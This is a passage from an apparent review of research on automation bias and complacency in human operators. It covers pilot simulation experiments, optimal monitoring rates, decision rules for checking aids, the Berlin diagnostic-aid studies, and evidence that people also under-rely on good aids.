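The students underestimated the reliability of both the aid's announcements and its advice, guessing a little over 80% for each. If they had been right, the aid would have failed to announce nearly one event in five, and nearly a fifth of its advice would have been wrong. People who used such an aid the way these students did would have scored well below the unaided group. So either the students did not act on what they believed about the aid, or they formed their low opinion of it only when answering the questionnaire.

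Students who had the aid found the tasks just as difficult as those without it and said they had tried just as hard. They were also no better with the joystick, so any attention they saved on the gauges did not go into flying the aircraft more accurately.

Skitka compared the students' errors with their questionnaire answers. Those who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors, especially commission errors, where the correlation was 0.66. This fits the responsibility explanation, but the students answered after the flights, and someone who had relied heavily on the aid might describe it that way whatever the original reason. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate also made more errors. The correlations suggest that those who believed it failed often made fewer, although Skitka describes the opposite relationship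 in the discussion. With 39 students in the analysis, these correlations are imprecise.

The basic finding held in a further experiment with a new group of 144 students and the same kind of aid. On average, they made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six opportunities for each.

The error rates are harder to apply to real work. The aid failed 12 times in about 67 minutes, or once every five or six minutes, which no airline would accept. Frequent failures give people good reason to keep checking, so pilots with far more reliable systems might check less than these students did. But pilots might also make fewer errors, because they have years of training and their own lives at stake. The students had only ten minutes of full practice, took part for course credit and faced no consequences if they missed a gauge. The experiment can't show which of these differences matters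 more. Its 41% and 65% are best read as evidence that an aid can cause both kinds of error, not as estimates of how often pilots make them.

### Did they look at the gauges?

The flight task could not show whether students who followed wrong advice had dismissed the gauges or never looked at them. Skitka and her colleagues used their written scenarios to find out.

In the first experiment, 70 students imagined flying an airliner with two engines. They heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students then chose between the engines 18 times. Each time, the researchers told them how often the computer was right, how often the gauges were right, and whether the nearest airport was close or far.

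The students showed no overall preference for the computer. On a scale from −1 for always following the gauges to +1 for always following the computer, their average score was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, the great majority followed it. When the two were equally reliable, the students as a group split about evenly. The distance to the airport did not affect their choices.

The average conceals two groups, as the most common individual scores were −0.33 and +0.33. Skitka took this as a sign that some people lean towards computers and others towards gauges. The design suggests a milder reading, that people favoured one source only when the two were equally reliable, which would do little harm. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 choices, the gauges were in another six, and the two were equal in the rest. Someone who always followed the better source would score exactly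 +0.33 by giving every tie to the computer, or −0.33 by giving every tie to the gauges.

Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they act before checking other sources, not because they see the other information and discount it. That supports the effort-saving explanation over the one based on the machine's authority.

However, the scenario made the comparison unusually easy. The students had as long as they liked, and each question stated the reliability of both sources in a single sentence. Choosing gauges that are right 80% of the time over a computer that is right 50% of the time takes no special vigilance. A pilot with a fire warning flashing has to find the relevant gauges, read them and decide how much weight to give them, and could still give them too little.

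Skitka herself suggested that unsure students in the flight task might have pressed the button simply because acting felt better than waiting. The aid always recommended doing something, while the gauges usually implied that the student should do nothing or something different. The engine scenario could not rule out this explanation because both sources called for action. A preference for action may have added to the commission errors in the flight task, but it cannot fully explain such errors in general, because Lyell and colleagues' medical students years later followed a false warning by withholding a safe medicine.

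## When is it sensible not to check a reliable aid?

The early experiments counted the failures people missed and the wrong advice they followed. Neither count shows that people relied on an aid too much, because checking takes time and attention they could use elsewhere. The students who had an aid missed more unannounced events but still scored higher overall. In *Attention and complacency* (2000), the psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki argued more generally that people should check a reliable system only as often as the risk warrants, and that someone who does this perfectly will still miss some failures. Moray developed the argument in a 2003 paper.

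### Why a missed failure proves so little

An operator with several instruments can read only one at a time. In a report for NASA, *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) compared the instruments to a queue waiting for a single server. If the fuel gauge and the engine gauge both need attention at the same moment, one has to wait, and the operator may miss what it shows in the meantime. The operator could avoid missing anything on one gauge by watching it constantly, but would then miss more on the others.

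Suppose a fault shows on a display for ten seconds and then disappears, and the risk justifies a look every 30 seconds. An operator who keeps to that schedule will catch a third of the faults. So the people who caught only a third of the failures in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment could have been looking often enough.

Bagheri and Jamieson conclude in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* that complacency means looking too seldom rather than missing signals. To show that an operator was complacent, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal operator would look, and then find that the real operator looked less often. NASA's old definition implied the same requirement, because without some standard nobody can judge whether an operator is justified in assuming that all is well.

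Moray distinguished three kinds of operator by how often they check, compared with the ideal rate. A *complacent* operator checks less often, a *sceptical* operator checks more often, and a *eutactic* operator, from the Greek for "well ordered", checks at the ideal rate. Sceptical operators catch more failures than eutactic ones, but their other work suffers.

The distinction affects who gets the blame after an accident. In a passage that Aerossurance reprints, Moray and Inagaki write that so-called complacent behaviour may instead be "the fault of poor systems design". An operator who correctly checks a display every 30 seconds can still miss a fault that shows for only ten, so more diligence is not the obvious remedy.

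This argument doesn't show that operators usually check as often as they should. Researchers can't judge that from whether an operator catches a failure, because a eutactic operator, who checks at the right rate, can still miss one, and a complacent operator can catch one by chance. Without a standard for how often operators should check, researchers can't tell who is complacent.

### How often should someone look at a gauge?

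Moray and Inagaki took their standard from the *sampling theorem*, a result in communication engineering. If the fastest movement in a signal repeats W times per second, readings taken 2W times per second are enough to reconstruct the whole signal. A gauge whose fastest swing takes ten seconds needs a reading every five seconds, because longer gaps can miss a swing. More frequent readings add no information.

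John Senders had proposed that people who watch instruments behave roughly like this. To test the idea, he and his colleagues filmed the eyes of people watching six gauges that moved at different speeds. The table compares the theorem's predictions with the averages for the three observers whose recordings were usable. The researchers corrected these averages for immediate second looks at the same gauge, which were indistinguishable on film from one long look.

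| Fastest movement of the gauge (cycles per second) | Predicted looks per minute | Observed looks per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 58 | 49 |
| 0.32 | 38 | 36 |
| 0.20 | 24 | 26 |
| 0.12 | 14 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 15 |
| 0.03 | 4 | 13 |

The observers looked more often at the faster gauges, but the difference was smaller than predicted. They looked at the slowest gauge more than three times as often as the theorem required. Senders and colleagues suggested that this was because people forget. A reading every 17 seconds is enough to reconstruct the signal only if the observer remembers the last one.

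Because of an equipment fault, the gauge that should have moved fastest did not move at all while one observer was being filmed. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second and 9 times in the third. By the tenth minute she had stopped looking at it. She watched the gauges that were still moving instead, which was sensible. But if the dead gauge had started working in the eleventh minute, she could easily have missed it.

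The sampling theorem doesn't suit most monitoring well, because it applies to someone who wants to know a gauge's exact position at every moment. Most operators only want to know whether the reading is within acceptable limits, a task Senders and colleagues called "check-reading". They came to think that the best guide to how often to look was how far the gauge had to stray to matter, relative to how much it normally varied. A gauge that moves quickly but rarely approaches its limit needs few looks.

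The theorem also leaves out the penalties for looking and for missing a problem. In *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, Sheridan (1970) estimates in advance how much a new reading is likely to improve the supervisor's decisions, and uses this to find the interval between readings that gives the highest payoff. *Supervisory sampling and control* describes an experiment in which people had to predict a changing signal while minimising the sum of a penalty for their readings and the square of their prediction error, so someone who took readings constantly could predict well and still score badly.

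A simplified case shows how such costs determine the best interval. Suppose failures occur at random, at an average rate of *f* per minute. Each minute that a failure goes unnoticed costs *h*, and each look costs *c*. An operator who looks every *T* minutes spends *c*/*T* per minute on looking. A failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 minutes on average, so delays cost *f* × *h* × *T*/2 per minute. The sum of the two is lowest when

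*T* = √(2*c* / (*f* × *h*)).

If each look means a loss of 1 unit, an unnoticed failure means a loss of 20 units per minute, and the system fails once every 1,000 minutes, the best interval between looks is 10 minutes. If engineers make the system a hundred times more reliable, the best interval becomes 100 minutes. The combined loss from looks and failures falls to a tenth, but a failure now goes unnoticed for 50 minutes on average instead of 5, so each one does ten times as much damage. An accident investigator might find that the operator had not looked for over an hour and call this complacency, although no other schedule would have led to a smaller loss in the long run.

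Limited attention affects how people prepare as well as what they monitor. In *Inattention to Rare Events*, Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011) ask why people were so unprepared for the global financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. In their economic model, people can process only limited information when planning for different situations. They are unprepared for a situation if it is improbable, if the best response to it has nothing in common with what works in normal times, and if each person gains by acting as others do. The first two conditions often hold in a control room, since emergencies are rare and emergency procedures can look nothing like routine work, but the third may not.

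### The standard depends on what counts as a cost

Bagheri and Jamieson calculated an optimum for the three-task flight simulation that Parasuraman and colleagues had used. The automated engine gauges showed 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. The more reliable automation corrected 14 of them and the less reliable corrected 9, leaving the operator 2 or 7 to catch, respectively. The operator had ten seconds to notice each one.

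The researchers first had people look at one part of the screen at different rates, in time with a metronome, and recorded the share of gauge failures they missed, or the share of time that the aircraft or the fuel was outside its limits. They then assumed that people could look at one part of the screen per second, and searched for the division of looks that minimized the sum of the three shares. The best division was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the joystick task every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds, and it was almost identical for both levels of reliability.

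This result, which seems to contradict the idea that reliable systems need less checking, follows from how the model penalizes missed failures. It counts the share missed, so missing two out of two failures is as bad as missing seven out of seven. The failures also came at random, so catching any given share of them required the same rate of looking, however many there were. If each missed failure carried a fixed penalty instead, a look at the more reliable automation would be worth only two-sevenths as much, and the best schedule would include fewer looks at the gauges.

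Bagheri and Jamieson recognised that people with the more reliable automation would "look for nothing" more often. They included this in their model only indirectly, through what people might miss elsewhere in the meantime. An operator who looks less often at more reliable automation could therefore be complacent by their standard but eutactic by one that assigns each failure a fixed penalty. Moray and Inagaki were right to demand a standard, but researchers may still disagree about which one to use.

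### A rule for checking

Many decision aids give advice on separate cases, such as prescriptions, so the user's question is whether to check this one. The answer depends on four quantities:

- *r* is the aid's reliability, so 1 − *r* is the chance that it is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that a check reveals the error if there is one.
- *L* is the loss that the user avoids by catching the error.
- *c* is the cost of the check, including whatever else the user could have done with the time.

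A check pays off only if the aid is wrong and the check reveals it, which happens with probability (1 − *r*) × *d*. The user then avoids a loss of *L*. The cost *c* arises every time, whether or not there is anything to find. Checking is therefore worthwhile on average when

(1 − *r*) × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The table works this out for a check that costs 1 and reveals 90% of errors.

| Reliability | Loss avoided | Average benefit of a check | Worth a cost of 1? |
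|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 200 | 10.8 | Yes |
| 99.9% | 200 | 0.18 | No |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 9 | Yes |

In the middle row, checking 10,000 cases would use 10,000 units and catch nine of the aid's ten errors, saving 1,800. The user would therefore lose less by letting all ten errors through. Each would be an omission or commission error if the user had better information to hand, but the user would still be right not to check.

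Dividing both sides by *d* × *L* gives the error rate above which checking is worthwhile. In the middle row this is 1 in 180, so the user should check any aid less than about 99.4% reliable. With a loss of 10,000, the limit is 1 in 9,000. Senders and colleagues had described the same idea for gauges: the losses from looking and from an unacceptable reading together set a threshold, and the observer looks when the probability of such a reading exceeds it.

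The decision to check should be based on the chance of error for the output the user has just received, which may differ a lot from the aid's overall error rate. The 90% reliable prescription program described earlier was wrong in 9 of the 28 cases where it gave a warning, but in only 1 of the 72 where it gave none. If a check reveals 90% of errors, checking a warning is worthwhile when the error would do more than about 3.5 times as much harm as the burden of checking. When there is no warning, the error would have to do more than 80 times as much harm. Cases without a warning could still deserve more scrutiny, because failing to stop a harmful medicine may do far more damage than withholding a safe one.

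The rule gives the same answer every time for identical cases. Schuler and Yang note in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation* that a rational operator could in theory calculate a threshold and then always use an alarm or always ignore it. They had 41 students complete 100 ten-second trials with a simulated surveillance drone. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target, which earned up to 10 points per trial, and looked for people in four photographs, which earned up to 5. They could see only one task at a time, and each switch took half a second. An aid indicated whether the photographs contained a threat, and it was right in 80 of the 100 trials.

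The students checked less as they gained experience. They accepted the aid's "safe" verdicts without looking at the photographs 44% of the time in the first quarter of the trials and 65% in the last. Their tracking scores rose from 156 to 202 points per quarter, while their detection scores stayed at about 100. Practice with the joystick probably accounts for some of the improvement in tracking. But the students had little incentive to check. A "safe" verdict was wrong in 11 of 70 trials, so looking at the photographs could gain a student at most 0.8 points on average, and it meant they had to stop tracking.

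### When the aid and the user disagree

Checking an aid often gives users only their own opinion, which may be worse than the aid's. The checking rule assumes instead that a check finds either an error or nothing.

Suppose a user and an aid answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The aid is right 94% of the time and the user 84%, and their errors are independent, meaning the user is no more likely to be wrong when the aid is wrong. We would expect the following results.

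| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid right** | 790 | 150 |
| **Aid wrong** | 50 | 10 |

The user and the aid disagree on about 200 questions, and the aid is right on 150 of them, or about 75%. If users know only these accuracies and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, they should side with the aid whenever they disagree. They will then follow wrong advice against their own correct judgement 50 times, but overruling the aid each time would replace those 50 errors with 150 others.

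Deferring to an aid can therefore be reasonable, even for someone who has looked at the evidence and disagrees. But the 75% is an average over all disagreements, and it can mislead when one of the answers is rare. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 cases are real engine fires. The aid will report a fire that the user does not see in about 15 of those cases and about 499 of the others. When the two disagree in this way, the aid is right only 3% of the time. The user might still act on the warning if ignoring a real fire would do far more harm than a needless shutdown, even though the warning is probably false.

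The errors may not be independent either. If the same blurred scan misleads both a doctor and an aid, they will be wrong together more often than in the table. Suppose both are wrong 40 times in 1,000 rather than 10, while each is still right as often as before. The aid is then right in 86% of disagreements, which strengthens the case for siding with it. But agreement is less reassuring, because when the two agree they are wrong about 4.7% of the time instead of 1.2%.

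Following an aid is still a mistake when it contradicts information that is certain to be right. The accuracies in the example are close to those in Skitka's flight task, but her students knew that their gauges were never wrong. Students without the aid lost points because they failed to notice events or respond in time. Once a student had read a gauge correctly, the aid's record was no longer a reason to follow it. Students who followed wrong advice could defend themselves only by arguing that checking the gauges was not worth looking away from the joystick task.

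### What the argument needs

To decide whether to skip checking, a user first has to know how reliable the aid is, and very high reliability is hard to establish from experience. An aid that is wrong once in 180 cases has about a 5% chance of getting 540 in a row right, so a user who wants to be reasonably sure that an aid is better than that needs to see it handle about 540 cases without an error. If the loss from an error were 10,000 rather than 200, the same reasoning would call for about 27,000 cases. These cases count only if the user finds out whether the aid was right. Schuler and Yang's students saw their scores after every trial, so they could learn about the aid's mistakes even when they had not checked. A doctor who accepts a wrong recommendation may never find out what happened to the patient.

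In *Complacency as a Causal Factor in Accidents*, Innes-Jones describes reduced monitoring as a calculated decision that weighs a lighter workload against the risk of a failure. But she stresses that people act on the risk they perceive, which may be very different from the actual risk. She cites research in which managers who had experienced a near miss then perceived less risk and made riskier decisions, apparently because they took a lucky escape as evidence that the system was safe. Users of an aid can make the same mistake if they count its undiscovered errors as successes.

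Conditions also have to stay as they were when the user learned how reliable the aid was. Suppose an aid that was 99.9% reliable falls to 95% after a software update or a change in the patients it assesses. With a loss of 200, the average benefit of a check rises from 0.18 to 9, so the user should start checking again. But someone who has stopped checking may have no sign that anything has changed. Occasional checks are therefore worth more than the rule suggests, because they also give the user information about later cases, which the rule doesn't count.

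The user also has to know the stakes, and whether a check is worthwhile depends on whose losses are counted. Checking takes up a doctor's time in a busy clinic, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a mistake. A doctor who counted only the harm to themselves could be right that checking wasn't worth the time, even if it would be well worth it for doctor and patient together. Passengers depend on pilots in the same way, though a pilot shares the danger.

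Finally, the aid's errors must not be concentrated in the cases where they do most harm. Imagine 10,000 cases. An error would cost 10,000 in 100 of them and 100 in each of the others, or about 200 on average. An aid that is 99.9% reliable makes ten errors. If these fall evenly across the cases, they will cost about 2,000 in total, and checking every case would not be worthwhile, though the user should still check the 100 dangerous ones if they are recognisable in advance. If all ten fall among those 100, they will cost 100,000. The aid is still 99.9% reliable, but it is wrong in one dangerous case in ten, and a user who could not tell which cases were dangerous would do better to check all 10,000.

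## Do people check less than they should?

Moray's argument meant that researchers who wanted to study complacency had to decide how much checking was enough and observe how much people did. From about 2006, the psychologist Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran a series of experiments designed to do both.

### A task that records every check

Engineering students supervised the air supply of a simulated space capsule. The system controlled the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. An alarm then came on, an aid named the fault, and the student ordered a repair. The repair took 60 seconds, and if it was the wrong one, the alarm stayed on. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

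The tank levels, flow rates and graphs that could confirm or contradict the diagnosis stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds. The computer therefore recorded everything each student opened. The researchers worked out in advance which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis, and scored students on the share of these they opened. This was their version of the normative model that Moray had asked for. It let them judge whether a student was complacent by what the student had checked, whether or not the student had missed anything.

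Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published the first full report in 2008. Their 24 students had used the aid before it gave a wrong diagnosis, and neither of the two groups they compared had been checking fully. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of the students, or five people, followed the wrong diagnosis.

In the next experiment, described in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found that a far higher share, 74% of 23 students, followed a wrong diagnosis, although the researchers had warned all of them to cross-check. On the first nine faults, which the aid diagnosed correctly, the students had opened 60% of the relevant readings on average. Those who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89%, and those who followed it had opened 49%.

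Bahner and colleagues also recorded how often students looked at the system while the aid was silent. Students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked as often as those who caught the error, and they were no more likely to miss a fault that the aid failed to announce. "Complacent" is therefore a poor description of a person, because someone can monitor the system carefully when the aid is silent and still check its advice too little.

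Manzey and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 56 students. Fourteen had no aid, and the other 42 used one of three versions. The first only named the fault, the second also listed what to do about it, and the third carried out the whole procedure once the student approved. Each version gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, and this rate did not differ reliably between versions. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

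Students with the aid correctly identified nearly all of the other 18 faults, compared with 91% for students without it. The researchers now counted only the readings that a student strictly needed to verify a diagnosis. While the aid was working properly, students who had it opened an average of 93.5% of these readings. Of the 18 students who followed the aid when it went wrong, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

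### Three routes to a commission error

Skitka concluded from her written scenarios that people make commission errors because they fail to look, not because they discount what they see. The 11 students in Berlin did look, so they might seem to have discounted the readings.

Judging by the timing of their clicks, students who would later follow the aid when it was wrong spent about as long on each reading as the other students did while it was right. When the aid was wrong, the students who caught the mistake slowed down sharply, as one would expect if they had noticed something odd, while those who followed the aid kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who followed it had looked at the readings without taking them in.

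They tested this in a second experiment with 88 students, which Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had first reported in *Misuse of automation*. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis. The researchers then asked the student what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and what those readings showed.

Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis, by three different routes:

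- **Not looking.** Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- **Looking without taking in.** Four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these said that the flow of nitrogen was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right. It was actually much lower.
- **Discounting.** One had opened all the readings, could report that they contradicted the aid, and followed it anyway. He could not give a clear reason.

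Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, 73 recalled all the readings they had needed, so the questions were probably not too hard. But the students answered after they had decided, and accepting a diagnosis may change what someone remembers. The airline pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning recalled signs of fire that were never there. A student who noticed the low nitrogen flow, dismissed it and then misremembered it would have given the same answers as one who never noticed it. The students who caught the error in the earlier experiment worked more slowly, which is better evidence because it does not depend on memory.

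The second route is hard to reconcile with the idea that people make these errors to save the effort of looking. Showing the contradictory information by default would probably have helped the six students who did not open everything, but the other five had already opened it.

The experiments agree less about how common the errors are. With nearly the same task, the share of students who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 12.5% to 74%. Part of the difference comes from what students had seen beforehand. In the experiment with the 12.5% rate, half of the 88 students had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis earlier in the session, and only two of those 44 followed the second one. Nine of the other 44 students, or about 20%, followed the wrong diagnosis. That is still far below 74%, but the groups in the earlier experiments were small. The share of students making the error who had checked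 incompletely also varied, from about 80% in Bahner and colleagues' experiment to 7 of 18 and 6 of 11 in the later ones. Only one student in the series was shown to have known about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, but the researchers asked the questions needed to establish this in only one experiment.

### Was it irrational to skip a check?

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey treated the early Berlin results as an answer to Moray. They reasoned that people had checked less than a normative model required, so their errors were more than the misses that operators can't avoid even when they check at a sensible rate.

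However, the standard in that model is complete verification. It specifies which readings would settle whether a diagnosis is right, but not whether checking them is worth the time. Moray's eutactic operator, who checks at the ideal rate, would take that into account. The score also could not rise above a full check, so the researchers had no measure of students who checked more than was worthwhile, as Moray's sceptical operator does.

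In the experiment with 56 students, the aid was wrong once in 19 diagnoses. Under the checking rule, even a full check that always revealed the error would have been worthwhile on average only if following a wrong diagnosis did more than 19 times as much harm as the check. Suppose a check took 15 seconds, which is plausible because students with the two simpler aids ordered the correct repair about 28 seconds after the alarm. A wrong repair would then have to waste nearly five minutes to justify checking every diagnosis. It wasted 60 seconds, plus the time the student needed to find the real fault, during which the capsule's air might drift further out of range. Measured in time alone, a student could have done better by skipping every check.

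The students also had little else to lose, since they received €70 for completing the study and the astronauts were imaginary. But a student who took the story seriously would have valued the capsule's oxygen highly, which would have made even the last reading worth opening. The experiments did not fix the size of the loss, so we cannot tell from them how much checking would have been best.

Some of the students' behaviour looks like a sensible way to save effort. Over the session they stopped opening readings that were useful but unnecessary, but kept opening the necessary ones at the same high rate. Manzey and colleagues described this as an optimisation. The students also checked less thoroughly when a check was more laborious. They opened 97.6% of the readings they needed when two were enough and 93.1% when they needed three or four. For the hardest faults, a full check also required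 them to adjust the system and watch the result, and they completed 91.1% of that check. Students who had already seen the aid fail checked more than those who had not. An operator who weighed the effort of checking against its benefits would change in each of these ways, though possibly by a different amount.

The better argument against the students is that the researchers had told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair, and the person who sets a job may know things about the aid or the stakes that the operator does not. Students who left checks incomplete relied on their own judgement instead, after seeing the aid get perhaps a dozen faults right. By the reasoning in the previous section, that is far too few to establish that an aid is highly reliable. But failing to follow an instruction is different from acting against one's own interests, and Moray asked how much checking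 is optimal.

The rational account doesn't explain as easily why people would look at information without taking it in. Skipping a check at least saves time, but these students spent the time opening readings and learned nothing from them. They may well have opened the readings because they had been told to, which took only a click, and skipped comparing them with what the diagnosis implied, which takes thought. But that is an odd way to save effort, since there is no point in opening a reading without thinking about it.

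Parasuraman and Manzey were right that rational checking does not explain every error, though the best evidence for this was not published in full until after their review. The early finding that students left readings unopened is much weaker evidence.

### People also rely too little on good aids

Other experiments point in the opposite direction. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, showed people pictures of blue and orange dots and asked which colour was more common. In a mostly blue picture, each dot had a 52% chance of being blue, so the answer was hard to see. An aid that was right 93% of the time also gave them an answer.

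The evidence was on the screen, so nobody had to decide whether to open it. People had to combine their own uncertain impression with the answer of an aid that was usually right. If the two colours are equally common, the odds that a 93% reliable aid is right are 93 to 7, or about 13 to 1. People should therefore overrule it only if their own impression favours the other colour by more than 13 to 1. With a 60% reliable aid, the threshold is 1.5 to 1. Bartlett and McCarley note that in earlier studies people shifted towards an aid's answer, but by less than this calculation requires.

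Three experiments compared people's performance with the aid to what seven strategies would have achieved. The best strategy is to weight each opinion by how well the person or aid giving it can tell the colours apart. One of the poor strategies is to accept any answer on which the person and the aid agree, and toss a coin whenever they disagree. The aid improved people's performance, but their results were closest to those of the two least efficient strategies. Most people would have done better by accepting every answer the aid gave.

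Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, found that people used the aid's advice inefficiently whether it was presented as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios or verbal descriptions. Bartlett varied the format to test whether people ignored the aid because they could not tell how certain its judgements were.

The shortfall also grew as the aids became more reliable. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved performance, but people fell far short of the best possible result with them, while coming close to it with the 60% aid.

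This follows from how much each aid can improve accuracy. Suppose someone is right 84% of the time alone and makes errors independently of the aid. Ideal use of the 60% aid would raise this to only about 84.5%, so a person who ignores it loses almost nothing. Ideal use of the 85% aid would raise it to about 91%, and of the 96% aid to about 97%. People who habitually give advice too little weight therefore lose more accuracy as the advice gets better. They could use the poor aid efficiently without understanding it, because ignoring it was nearly ideal.

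Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, confirmed the pattern with 127 people. They also varied the difficulty of the task. People fell furthest short of ideal performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which they had most reason to accept help.

In a similar comparison, *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* found that people working with a fairly accurate aid were considerably less efficient than pairs of people working together. This counts against the idea that people defer to machines as authorities, at least when they can see the evidence for themselves and have nothing else to attend to.

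To perform ideally in these experiments, people have to know how accurate the aid is, how accurate they are, and how strong their impression is on each trial. Those who fall short may lack this knowledge rather than distrust the aid. But people often did worse than they would have by always accepting the aid's answer, which requires knowing only that the aid is more accurate than they are.

### When is an aid worth having at all?

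In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled the results of 20 studies of aids that diagnose or warn, and estimated that an aid must be at least about 70% reliable to be useful. Below that, people tended to perform better with no aid. Some people used these aids anyway, particularly when other tasks kept them busy.

The estimate is an average over many tasks, so it may not hold for a particular one. An aid that is right 70% of the time would be valuable to someone who is guessing but nearly worthless to an expert. How often the problem occurs also matters, as the prescription program showed.

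Still, an ideal user would never do worse with a poor aid than without one, because they could always ignore it. If real users do worse, the aid must be distracting or misleading them. Student pilots whose 60% reliable alarm mostly gave false warnings detected fewer than half as many failures in busy periods as pilots with no alarm. People who judged coloured dots with a 60% reliable aid did not do worse, perhaps because they had only one thing to do.

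These results suggest that people adjust their reliance on aids less than they should as the aids get better or worse. They make some use of aids they should ignore, and overrule aids they should nearly always follow.

### How overreliance and underreliance coexist

Dzindolet and colleagues noted in 2001 that operators often both underuse aids and rely on them too much. These can both be true because researchers usually find overreliance by looking at cases where the aid is wrong, and underreliance by looking at all cases.

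The table shows how the two can occur together. It assumes 1,000 two-way choices, an aid that gets 930 of them right, and a user who gets 84% right without the aid and whose errors are independent of the aid's. The ideal user in the last row follows the 13-to-1 rule. The figures are approximate numbers of wrong final answers.

| How the user decides | Aid right (930 cases) | Aid wrong (70 cases) | All 1,000 |
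|---|---|---|---|
| Has no aid | 149 | 11 | 160 |
| Tosses a coin whenever they disagree | 74 | 41 | 115 |
| Always follows the aid | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Weighs both ideally | 10 | 43 | 53 |

In the 70 cases where the aid is wrong, the person who tosses a coin makes 41 errors, nearly four times as many as without the aid. An experimenter who looked only at those cases would report a strong automation bias. But over all 1,000 cases, this person's main fault is relying on the aid too little. They make more than twice as many errors as the ideal user, and would make fewer by always following the aid.

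The ideal user is wrong in 43 of the 70 cases, slightly more often than the coin-tosser. An experiment that counted only the aid's failures would therefore make the ideal user look more biased than the coin-tosser, even though the ideal user relies on the aid exactly as much as they should.

This defence applies to the people who judged the coloured dots, since nobody could be sure about those, but not to the Berlin students, whose readings unequivocally contradicted the wrong advice, as the gauges did in Skitka's flight task. The experiments also tested different steps in a decision. The Berlin experiments mainly tested whether people looked for contradictory evidence and took it in. In the dot experiments everyone looked, and the difficulty was how much weight to give the aid. A doctor could plausibly fail at both steps, by accepting a program's advice on a busy morning without opening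 the patient's record, and then using a weak hunch to overrule equally good advice about another patient whose record was open.

The remedies for the two failings conflict. Telling people to trust the aid less may lead them to check more often, but also to overrule it more often based on an uncertain impression. A hospital that wants fewer mistakes overall would need to know which failing causes more of them, and it could not learn that just by counting the times its doctors accepted wrong advice.

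### Is complacency a folk model?

While the Berlin group was trying to measure complacency, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that there was nothing definite to measure. They called complacency a *folk model*, an everyday notion that seems to explain behaviour but doesn't.

They complained that a folk model replaces one big word with another instead of breaking it down into parts that someone could observe. Researchers had variously equated complacency with self-satisfaction, overconfidence and a low index of suspicion, but self-satisfaction is no easier to spot in a controller's behaviour than complacency is. They also thought a folk model was hard to disprove because it does not specify what evidence would show it to be false. Their third complaint was that its meaning is so loose that people can apply it to almost any accident.

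Critics of the term "complacency" go further than Moray, arguing that nobody can rigorously define the optimal rate of checking for a real control room, so complacency can never be proved. Bagheri and Jamieson had trouble choosing what to count as a cost even in a simulation with three tasks, which gives this argument some support.

Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending three of the ideas that Dekker and Hollnagel had attacked in the same way: mental workload, trust in automation and *situation awareness*, a person's current grasp of what is happening in a system and what will happen next. They cited many experiments in which researchers had measured these with behaviour, physiological recordings and questionnaires. They also argued that the three were distinct from performance. A driver can have a poor grasp of the traffic and still arrive safely, so a researcher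 who reports poor situation awareness is not just reporting that something went wrong.

That is a good defence of those three ideas, but it does not automatically extend to complacency. Trust is an attitude, so researchers can ask people about it. Complacency, as most researchers use the word, includes a judgment that someone should have checked more, and a recording of behaviour cannot show how much they should have checked.

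The Berlin experiments do more to answer the complaint that explanations based on complacency cannot be proved wrong. They measured complacency by the share of necessary readings that a person opened, so the results could show that an error had some other cause. In 2012, 11 of the 18 students who had followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. Insufficient checking could not explain their errors, and the researchers had to look for another cause.

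They could do this because their computer logged every click and they had listed the necessary readings beforehand. Accident investigators seldom have such a log or list. Cockpit recorders capture what the instruments showed and what the crew said, but usually not where anyone was looking. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection still applies when an accident report attributes a crash to complacency on that evidence.

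## Why do failures of a reliable aid so often go uncaught?

Wiener and Curry suspected in 1980 that people would cope badly when equipment that had always seemed reliable failed. May, Molloy and Parasuraman varied the reliability of automation in a 1993 study and found that people caught a larger share of its failures when it failed often, though even then they did worse than people who monitored the system without automation. Bagheri and Jamieson also found in 2004 that people monitored highly reliable automation poorly, particularly when nobody had explained why it behaved as it did.

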